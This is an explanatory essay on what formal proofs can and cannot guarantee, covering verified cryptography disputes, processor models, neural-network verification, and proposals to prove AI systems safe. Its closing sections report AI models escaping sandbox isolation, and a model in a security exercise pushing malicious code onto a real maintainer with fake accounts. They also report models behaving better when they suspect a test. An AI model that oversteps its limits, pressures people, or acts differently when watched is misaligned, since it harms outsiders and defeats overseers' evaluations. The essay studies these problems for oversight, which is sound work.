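The agent found no memory faults in the proved code. The theorems only partly explain this, because the Lean language prevents most such faults. The unproved archive reader is also written in Lean, and its fault was requesting too much memory, not reading or writing in the wrong place. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory faults, so they were a weak test of the theorem's guarantee that the right data comes back.

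A checking tool is also code that the proof doesn't cover. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude found more than a hundred ways the Linux kernel's checker for small user programs broke its own safety rules, and several dozen such faults in the Rust compiler. One fault in the Linux checker, dating from 2020, let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. The checker correctly treated a certain address as never zero, but it applied this rule even when a program compared only the lower 32 bits of the address. Those bits can all be zero in a nonzero 64-bit address, so the checker reached a false conclusion and allowed a dangerous read.

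The small, independent proof checkers that de Moura recommends reduce the risk of accepting a false theorem, but only if somebody runs them.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

In February 2026, whether anyone had run the proofs became a central question in a public argument involving Cryspen, a company that maintains libcrux, an encryption library it had partly verified. In late 2025, libcrux had silently produced wrong results on certain types of machine. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, reported further faults in Cryspen's libraries in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) and asked whether the formal verification community habitually promised too much.

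One of these faults was in a 32-bit message counter in unproved code. After about four billion messages, the counter returned to zero, and the program began to reuse numbers that must never repeat under the same key. Depending on the cipher, an attacker could then read or forge messages.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), arguing that proof rules out whole classes of bugs in the code it covers, so people can concentrate their reviews and tests on the rest. Bhargavan admitted having personally introduced the 2025 fault, in a substitute for a special processor instruction. The substitute never ran on the newer machines Bhargavan used for testing. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen's documentation stated which parts the company had proved, and that nobody had yet found a bug in those parts.

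Bhargavan also gave figures for HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unproved support code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the support code, though it makes up just over 1% of the total.

Symbolic Software then searched the parts of libcrux that Cryspen described as verified. Its paper *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports two errors in a specification and one false statement in a proof. All three concerned ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key.

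To save space, ML-KEM rounds numbers from 0 to 3,328 to a smaller number of bits, d, and later restores them approximately. To restore a number y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division always rounds down, so programmers first add half the divisor:

(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). Somebody had apparently copied the number from the opposite calculation, which divides by 3,329 and where 1,664 is correct. With d = 4, the specification restored 0 as 1,664 / 16 = 104.

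The program used the correct formula, so the error didn't affect any messages. But the program and its specification disagreed, so a proof that they matched should have failed. It passed because the build settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it, although Cryspen's documentation listed it as fully verified. The false statement in the proof was that numbers up to 4,095 always fit in a single bit. The build also skipped checking this statement by default, because the check was slow.

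Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen works on verified software, so both have a commercial interest in this argument. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient while Cryspen investigated.

Some of Bhargavan's and Symbolic Software's technical claims are compatible. The program was right in both cases of specification error, so these errors don't contradict Bhargavan's statement if "verified code" means only the code that runs. But proofs that nobody had checked can't be the reason the program was right. Bhargavan also wrote that Cryspen re-verified all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software has stronger evidence on this point. It found no automatic run that switched on the slow proofs, and it published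 the relevant settings and line numbers.

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software gives a final count of thirteen faults, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. The 2025 fault had caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their proofs and how regularly they ran them. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extended the criticism to Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the prover.

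Unchecked proofs are easier to prevent than the other failures described here. A project can run every proof on every release and publish an automatically generated list of whatever the verifier accepted without proof. The list would have exposed the gap between Cryspen's documentation and its build settings, and would also show when an agent had assumed what it was supposed to prove.

### Comparing a machine model with the machine

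People who write a machine model of a processor start from the manufacturer's manual, which can be wrong. They can test the model by loading the same values into it and a real processor, running one instruction on both, and comparing the results. Repeating this for every instruction of a long program also tests combinations that nobody would have chosen by hand.

Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) modeled 3,155 instruction variants of the x86-64 instruction set. They tested the model on more than 7,000 cases for individual instructions and on programs designed to test compilers. The tests revealed errors in the x86-64 reference manual and in earlier models. A model that followed the manual exactly would therefore have been wrong, and a valid proof based on it could have led to false conclusions about the real program.

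Tests of a processor model can cover only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. But every proof about the processor can use the same model, and Leip argues that this spreads the work of checking it across those proofs. A mistake in the model can therefore undermine many proofs.

OpenNET reports that 1.7 million random programs revealed no previously unknown disagreement between Claude's Python interpreter and CPython. The 3/p rule then gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 570,000 programs from the same generator would reveal one. This bound may not hold for programs that people write, which may use rarer features or combine them differently.

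A model that matches the manual can still fail to match a particular chip. Matt Dillon discovered that the operating system DragonFly BSD sometimes crashed under heavy load on AMD processors, and AMD confirmed that the processors were at fault. OSDev Wiki's *CPU Bugs* explains that the crashes came from certain sequences of two common instructions, one that takes a value off the stack and one that returns from a function. A proof about DragonFly BSD would have assumed that both instructions always work. Similarly, the FENCE fault in the PicoRV32 processor could make a program proved correct against the official RISC-V description lose the contents of a register.

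### Timing, memory disturbance and faulty chips

Some failures happen even though every instruction gives the result that the manual promises. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte password with the correct one, a byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so one can prove it correct. But it runs slightly longer when more of the first bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the next. That takes at most

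16 × 256 = 4,096

different guesses instead of up to 2^128, although the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to get a clear measurement. Information that leaks through running time, power use or similar physical effects is called a side channel.

Programmers avoid this leak by writing code that does the same work whatever the secret is. The compiler can undo this precaution by replacing a slower calculation with a simple "if" when it detects that both give the same answer. The substitution is correct under the rules of the programming language, because those rules don't cover timing. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has this problem and that Cryspen doesn't prove its compiled code free of side channels.

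Philipp's agents checked for timing leaks with two tools. TIMECOP looks for decisions and memory addresses that depend on secret data. dudect runs the program many times on two groups of inputs and compares the running times statistically. Philipp made the agents fix the code until it passed both, but calls the result validated rather than proved, because a leak that the tools didn't trigger could remain.

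The Meltdown fault shows how a processor can leak secret data. To save time, a processor starts work on later instructions before it finishes checking whether the program may read an address. If the check fails, it discards the result, and the registers and memory end up as the manual requires. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. By timing later reads, an ordinary program could use those traces to reconstruct kernel data. According to OSDev Wiki, the affected Intel designs date back to 1995. A model that covers only registers and memory can describe each of these instructions correctly and still miss the leak.

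Almost every proof also assumes that a stored value stays the same until something writes to it, but memory chips can break this assumption. They store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and if a program reads the same row very many times in quick succession, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and change their bits. An attacker can do this deliberately to alter data that the program has no permission to write. Invariants then fail because the data has changed without any step of the program changing it.

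Finally, a single chip can be defective even when its design is correct. In 2021 engineers at Meta described a processor in the company's data centres that gave 0 instead of 156 as the whole-number part of 1.1^53. A program used such results as file sizes, so some files went missing, and the processor reported no error. Most other calculations on the same chip came out right. Neither a proof nor testing the program on another machine would have revealed the defect.

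### How far more proof can narrow the gaps

Advocates of proof can reply that most of these failures call for more proof. A proof about machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base and can also cover the runtime and start-up code. Newer machine models also describe interrupts and devices that write directly to memory. Chip designers can prove that a processor's RTL follows the official instruction set, and then that the gates match the RTL. Together, these proofs would connect a program's specification to the circuit that runs it.

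The reply is right for many of the faults described here. An attempt to prove all of lean-zip correct, including Lean's runtime, would have failed at both faults. An attempt to prove the Linux checker correct would have failed where the checker compares only half an address. Proofs about processor designs have already exposed the FENCE fault and might have exposed AMD's.

In response to the faults in the agents' FrodoKEM and SSH programs, Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish a formal version of each standard. Both faults would then have caused proof obligations to fail. But Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM was a formal version of a published standard, and it was wrong. A standards body can make the same kind of mistake, although more people would see it.

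A simple way to catch mistakes like the one in ML-KEM is to run the specification and compare its output with the published standard, which determines the right answer for any input. Even the input 0 would have exposed the wrong constant. Bhargavan's team is now trying specifications written in Rust, which programmers can run like any other code. Running a specification is still testing, but a specification is usually shorter and simpler than the finished program.

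Side channels are harder to rule out because someone has to think of them first. After Meltdown, researchers could add the cache to their models and prove that a program leaves no secrets there, but few people would have known to include that effect earlier. Such a proof also depends on how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers can change from one processor to the next.

A proof can't rule out a defective chip or a disturbed memory cell. Engineers can prove that a circuit diagram is correct, but they have to measure a particular chip to find out whether it matches the diagram. If they also modeled its transistors or electric charge, they would still have to check that model against real materials. Chips also wear out, so a measurement made at the factory can become out of date.

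This supports the view that running programs is still necessary, but not that every program needs its own long series of tests. Engineers can compare a machine model with a processor once and reuse the result for every program. Data-centre operators can find defective chips by regularly running calculations with known answers on each machine. They can also run important calculations on two machines and compare the results. These measures protect both proved and unproved programs, whereas testing one program before release does little to protect it from a chip that fails a year later.

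### Evidence that would show the gap is small

Counts of known faults are only partial evidence because they depend on where people looked. Kobeissi's thirteen faults come from a deliberate search of one company's libraries, and lean-zip's two come from a single weekend of fuzzing. HACL\* has a longer record, but Bhargavan doesn't give the total number of bugs or say how much people used each part.

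A better study would choose perhaps 20 widely used proved systems before anyone knew their fault records, and pair each with an unproved system that does the same job. Independent teams would attack both for the same time, and the maintainers would report every fault that users found over several years. The researchers would record whether each fault lay in proved code, a specification, unproved code, a tool or the machine. If most were in unproved code, and their number fell as the proofs covered more code, that would be strong evidence that more proof can prevent these failures. If specification errors kept appearing at the same rate, people would still have to find them by using the systems.

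The study would take years, but developers can measure the strength of their specifications sooner. They can plant faults in a program, as chip engineers do to judge their assertions, and count how many make its proof fail. This method would have revealed the problem with FrodoKEM to Philipp, since the proofs about run-time errors would still have held after the number of bits was changed from two to three. To find requirements that planted faults can't reveal, two teams could independently write specifications from the same standard, then look for inputs on which the two disagree. Philipp proposes something similar with independent AI agents, which would take people little extra work, though agents built on the same model may misread the standard in the same way.

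The most useful evidence of a machine model's accuracy would be a public record of how many instructions the model and real processors had both carried out, on which chips, and how often their results had differed. A billion instructions without a disagreement would be stronger evidence if they included interrupts, rare instructions and full memory than if they came from one program repeating the same loop. Data-centre operators could also publish how many wrong answers defective hardware produces per million machine-hours. A buyer could then compare that rate with the rate of failures that the program's proof is supposed to prevent.

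## Whether AI models themselves can be verified by analysis

Engineers have a complete description of every AI model they build, but no specification for most of what they want it to do. Today's language models are neural networks, long calculations made of simple steps. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and one further number, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training sets these numbers, called parameters, without anyone choosing them. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a very large collection of examples.

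A programmer can read every operation in a network and still not know why it gives a particular answer. A proof about ordinary code can start from the programmer's reasons for thinking the code works, but billions of learned parameters come with no such reasons.

The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle. One sentence can define sorting, but nobody has a precise definition of "harmless". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Whether a chatbot's reply does harm likewise depends on what the recipient does with it, which the developer can't know in advance.

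### Local robustness

Researchers who verify neural networks prove much narrower properties. The one they study most is local robustness, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A network is locally robust around an input it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every input within a set distance of that one.

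For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose x is a picture of a cat and the distance is one step, so each number may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. That allows up to 3^3072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. No tester could run the network on every picture, but one proof can show that it labels all of them "cat".

The proof uses a person's label for the original picture as the right answer, so nobody has to define what a cat looks like. It doesn't cover other photographs. If the photographer had stood slightly to the left, most of the pixel values would have changed by more than one step, and the new picture would need its own proof.

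### Bounds that are too wide

The usual method of proof is bound propagation. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest values of each input and works out the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron, one layer at a time. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the property holds.

Simple bounds are often too wide to prove anything. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both copy an input x that lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0. But a verifier that records only a range for each neuron has

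0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, so −1 ≤ a − b ≤ 1.

The difference could be −1 only if x were 0 and 1 at the same time. The verifier doesn't track that both values come from the same input, so it can't even prove that the difference is below 0.5. Like the static analyser that didn't track whether numbers were odd or even, it is sound but raises false alarms.

These errors grow from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain ranges instead of a finer method for part of the calculation, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

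The finer method, called CROWN, describes each neuron with formulas in the original inputs. In the example, the formulas are a = x and b = x, so the difference is exactly 0. CROWN loses precision where a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, because a straight-line formula can't follow the bend at zero. If the total z can be anything from −1 to 1, the method uses the upper limit (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this gives 0.5, although the neuron's real output is 0.

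When the bounds are still too wide, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where z is negative and one where it isn't. The neuron follows a straight line in each case, so the error disappears. But 30 such neurons can produce 2^30 cases, or about a billion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that this kind of verification is NP-complete, so a fast method for all such networks would also give a fast method for SAT.

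Memory can also run out. In one test, the parameters of a single large layer took up 4 GB, but computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took nearly 27 GB. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each needed.

### From 275 parameters to a trillion

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a group led by the University of Illinois. This table gives some of its results, counting a property as settled if the tool either proved it or found a counterexample:

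| What the network does | Parameters | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|
| Steers a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Labels pictures, using a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Sorts pictures into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Labels pictures, using the older VGG16 design | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

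Analysis has worked well on the aircraft networks. They have only five inputs, such as the position of the other aircraft, so engineers can specify what the advice should be over whole regions of possible situations. When researchers first checked whether the networks met these specifications, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all of them with a time limit of about two minutes each.

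The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but the organisers of that test had removed every picture that a simple method could handle. Transformers, the design behind language models, also multiply computed values by each other, which makes bounds widen quickly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this problem and reports bounds about five times narrower than plain ranges on artificial transformers with up to 265,000 parameters.

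One tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties. It may have done so, but the competition doesn't require proofs that an independent checker could examine, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems wrong. The transformer test was unlikely to expose a false claim, because its designers had also removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce checkable proofs.

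Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that this makes the verifiers' conclusions irrelevant. That claim is too strong for small networks, since at least one tool in the competition, PyRAT, can allow for rounding. But a result very close to the boundary between two labels may not hold on a particular chip.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. The two small transformers sorted only about 60% of pictures correctly into ten categories. Another network in the competition, trained specifically to be robust, labelled 84% of pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66%. When the allowed change to each picture was four times larger, a network trained for changes of that size labelled 57% correctly, and robustness could be proved for 35%.

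Language models are far larger. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls a model with a few billion parameters very small, yet already far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and about 14 million times as many as the small transformers.

Language also has no obvious equivalent of changing each pixel by one step, because one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One set of competition problems deals with questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each question, and several rewordings of it, into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains those lists. Nobody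 verifies the language model that produced the lists, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

AI may speed up progress on the tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, was only slightly behind the winner, and its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it in two months. A faster verifier would help with larger networks, but it would still need a property to prove.

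### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Two proposals had much broader goals than robustness. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro described mathematical proof as the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. They wanted proofs about, among other things, the behaviour of drones and machines that make DNA.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more general plan with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

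Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow. The world model would give the probabilities of different weather conditions, levels of demand and breakdowns. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million. If the verifier accepts a proof that the plan meets this limit, the plan goes ahead. Nobody has to understand the neural network that wrote the plan, just as nobody has to trust an AI model whose proof has passed a proof checker.

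The problem is harder if a network controls the power grid directly, because the proof then has to cover the network's response to every situation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof of this kind may be intractable. Ammann instead proposes training a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

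The simulated drone in the competition shows how such a certificate works. The certificate is a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the quantity falls at every step from every starting point in some region, the drone must eventually settle. Turing used the same idea in 1949 to show that a program ends. The winning tool proved 68 of the 80 drone properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. However, a small neural network trained to imitate the physics of flight calculated the drone's motion. The proofs apply to this imitation, and a real drone might behave differently.

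### Objections and replies

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

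Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the world models needed to prove safety against the most serious threats. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. The model would also need data about a particular body. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

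A critical reply posted with Dickson's essay objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposals made. The proposals included narrower goals, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI hardware with a remote off switch. People can already write a specification that lists forbidden sequences, and checking an order against it doesn't require a model of the human body. This answers the objection about simulation well, but it gives up part of the original ambition. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or short harmless pieces that somebody later joins into a dangerous one.

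*Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the related criticism that a world model only moves the problem, because engineers then have to show that the model is accurate. It favors studying the possible threats directly. But moving the problem can help if the new version is easier to check. Engineers can compare a model of a power grid with years of measurements and reuse it for every plan, just as many proofs share one model of a processor. The objection is much stronger for a model of how millions of people will respond to a chatbot.

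Dickson also objects that buyers can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of checking which system is sending the replies. Ammann treats this as an unsolved problem and lists several fields that might help, including methods for proving facts about a system without revealing its secrets.

Dickson expected AI to help write proofs, but not to help with the harder work of modelling the world until it was far more capable than human experts. The proofs about Signal and other software have confirmed the first prediction. They are weak evidence against the second, because they required a model of a processor, which people had designed and documented, rather than a model of biology or society.

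### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest test of Dalrymple's plan is a £59 million programme, also designed by Dalrymple, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked such guarantees.

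In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA instead put the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

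The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but this turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

By December 2026 the programme was concentrating on tools and cybersecurity. It had given £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Some of the earlier work on physical systems continues, including a project on the supply of medicines. The plan still includes research on how to formally describe neural networks and uncertain environments. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

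Tegmark has moved in a similar direction. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) presents a project to verify Signal's code with proofs that AI agents can help to write. These changes show where two of the leading advocates of provably safe AI now expect proof to be useful soonest. They don't show that the original proposals were impossible, since ARIA's stated reasons for its change were the speed of AI progress and the state of politics.

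### What is within reach

Proving an AI model safe is a different task from proving something about the ordinary software around it. Suppose a company runs an AI agent inside a container, a program that controls what the agent can reach. The company could try to prove that

for every sequence of bytes the agent produces, the container sends messages only to approved addresses.

A proof that a container lets an AI model send only approved messages has the same form as the theorems about open-source libraries. It covers anything the model might do, so it doesn't need to refer to the model's parameters. ARIA's new projects aim, among other things, to contain AI agents, and the results on compiled software suggest that such proofs are feasible, though with the usual gaps in specifications and machine models. But an approved message can still do harm, for instance by persuading an employee to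 switch the container off.

People can also prove properties of the code that a model writes, as earlier examples show, but those proofs don't restrict what the model does next. *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that a simple loop is enough to turn an AI tool that gives advice into an agent that acts on that advice.

For many precise rules, it is easier to prove that the surrounding software enforces the rule than to prove that the model follows it. If a model must never delete a file without an approval code, the developer can put a short program between the model and the files, and prove that this program blocks every deletion request that lacks a code. The developer then doesn't have to show that the model will never make such a request.

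Some important properties can't be enforced in this way because they compare the model's behaviour in different situations. One is that a model acts the same whether or not it can tell that it is being tested. A program that checks only one action can't determine what the model would have done in a different situation, so a proof about the model itself would be valuable. The competition's new format for specifications can express properties that compare several runs of the same network, but the networks in the competition are tiny compared with a language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests a theoretical approach based on matching types of transformer with simpler machines that mathematicians already understand.

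A convincing first result would be a proof about a competitive language model with at least a few billion parameters, verified by an independent checker. It might show that, for every task description of up to 1,000 words, replacing the name of a test server with the name of a real one never changes which command the model issues. This would be far from a proof that the model is harmless, but it would cover behaviour across all those tasks, which no existing method can do for a model of that size. A proof that worked only for small changes to one chosen prompt would establish only local robustness.

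The world-model approach needs empirical evidence. A team could publish a proved limit on how often a fleet of drones will crash and then compare it with the crash rate over several years of flights, counting crashes from causes nobody had modelled. If the limit were one crash in a million flights, confirming it with 95% confidence would take about three million flights without a crash, according to the 3/p rule.

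## What follows for oversight that relies on tests

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so regulators, outside assessors and developers' own safety staff judge these models mainly by what they do in tests. This oversight depends on inferring how a model will behave in ordinary use from how it behaves in a test. In 2026 that inference became weaker for AI models, while proofs began to offer an alternative to testing for the software that AI systems write.

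### Rules that rest on tests

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Developers who follow it evaluate each model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies and report the results to the EU's AI Office. They also gather other evidence, such as research literature, analysis of how harm could occur, and monitoring after release. But before release, only the evaluations show what a particular model does.

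OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the EU rules and a similar Californian law. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 as the foundation of this approach. Under that earlier framework, a model's capabilities determine what the company may do with it. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, and senior management can reject its advice.

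A model reached the upper level for the first time in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded from further evaluations that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards.

By then OpenAI was already rewriting its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the new rules for each stage. During research, models run in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Before employees use a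 model, the company tests its alignment, or whether it reliably acts as intended. At release, the company adds protection against misuse. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

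A safety case can include proofs, but much of the evidence for AI models still comes from tests. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The natural evidence for such a claim is that testers tried hard to get the model to carry out attacks and failed.

Outside graders also reward testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, but OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran more kinds of evaluation and worked with a range of external testers. Future rules may also favor testing, since OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release.

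### Asking for a proof instead

An overseer of AI-written software doesn't have to rely on tests alone. For example, a hospital buying a program that opens X-ray files from other clinics can require a proof that no file can make the program read or write outside its own memory. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, then runs the proof checker, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the supplier.

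The supplier does most of the work, because finding a proof takes far more effort than checking it, as with the helper assertions for chip designs. People also don't have to read the proof, because the checker verifies it. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 16 working years to read the proof about Signal's encryption code, compared with 130 hours to read its specifications and processor description.

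People still have to review the specification, the machine model, and everything the supplier assumed or exempted from proof. The hospital's theorem, for example, would still hold if the program showed every X-ray upside down. The overseer also has to run every proof, including the slow ones, and confirm that the program in service is the one the theorem describes. If the two files have the same SHA-256 hash, that is enough to confirm this.

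A buyer who writes the specification before seeing the program is better protected than one who accepts the supplier's version, because an AI agent that can't prove the program meets the original specification may prove that it meets a weaker one. Most buyers lack the skills to write a specification, but a regulator or trade body could write specifications for common risks for many buyers to use.

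Proofs about the containers that AI agents run in would also help people oversee the models. In an internal test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### When a model notices the test

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, during a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026)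 found that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI then investigated why this had happened, using simulated tools with no internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of experiments. In the first, the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary from which the model resumes a long task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run.

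They also asked the model directly about the same situation. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An overseer who tested the model with such questions would have expected it to stop. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they had said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on how the question is worded, since the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

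The second set used 100 simulated security exercises, which the researchers ran several times with each model. This table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
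| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack was out of scope or harmful, which looks more reassuring.

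However, the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models behaving well because they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. AISI had already warned in April, after testing for sabotage of safety research, that the results should be read cautiously because models were becoming more aware of tests.

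Test recognition can greatly weaken the evidence. Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempt in 300 runs, which by the 3/p rule would put its rate below 1% in exercises like these, though the real limit is weaker because the runs used only 100 different exercises. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of 300 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and if all 30 are clean, they put that rate below only 10%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and then the overseer doesn't know which 30 runs to count.

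A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can distort results the other way, because it may then do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do in a real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 called a real person simulated, and OpenAI has reported that models claimed to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work.

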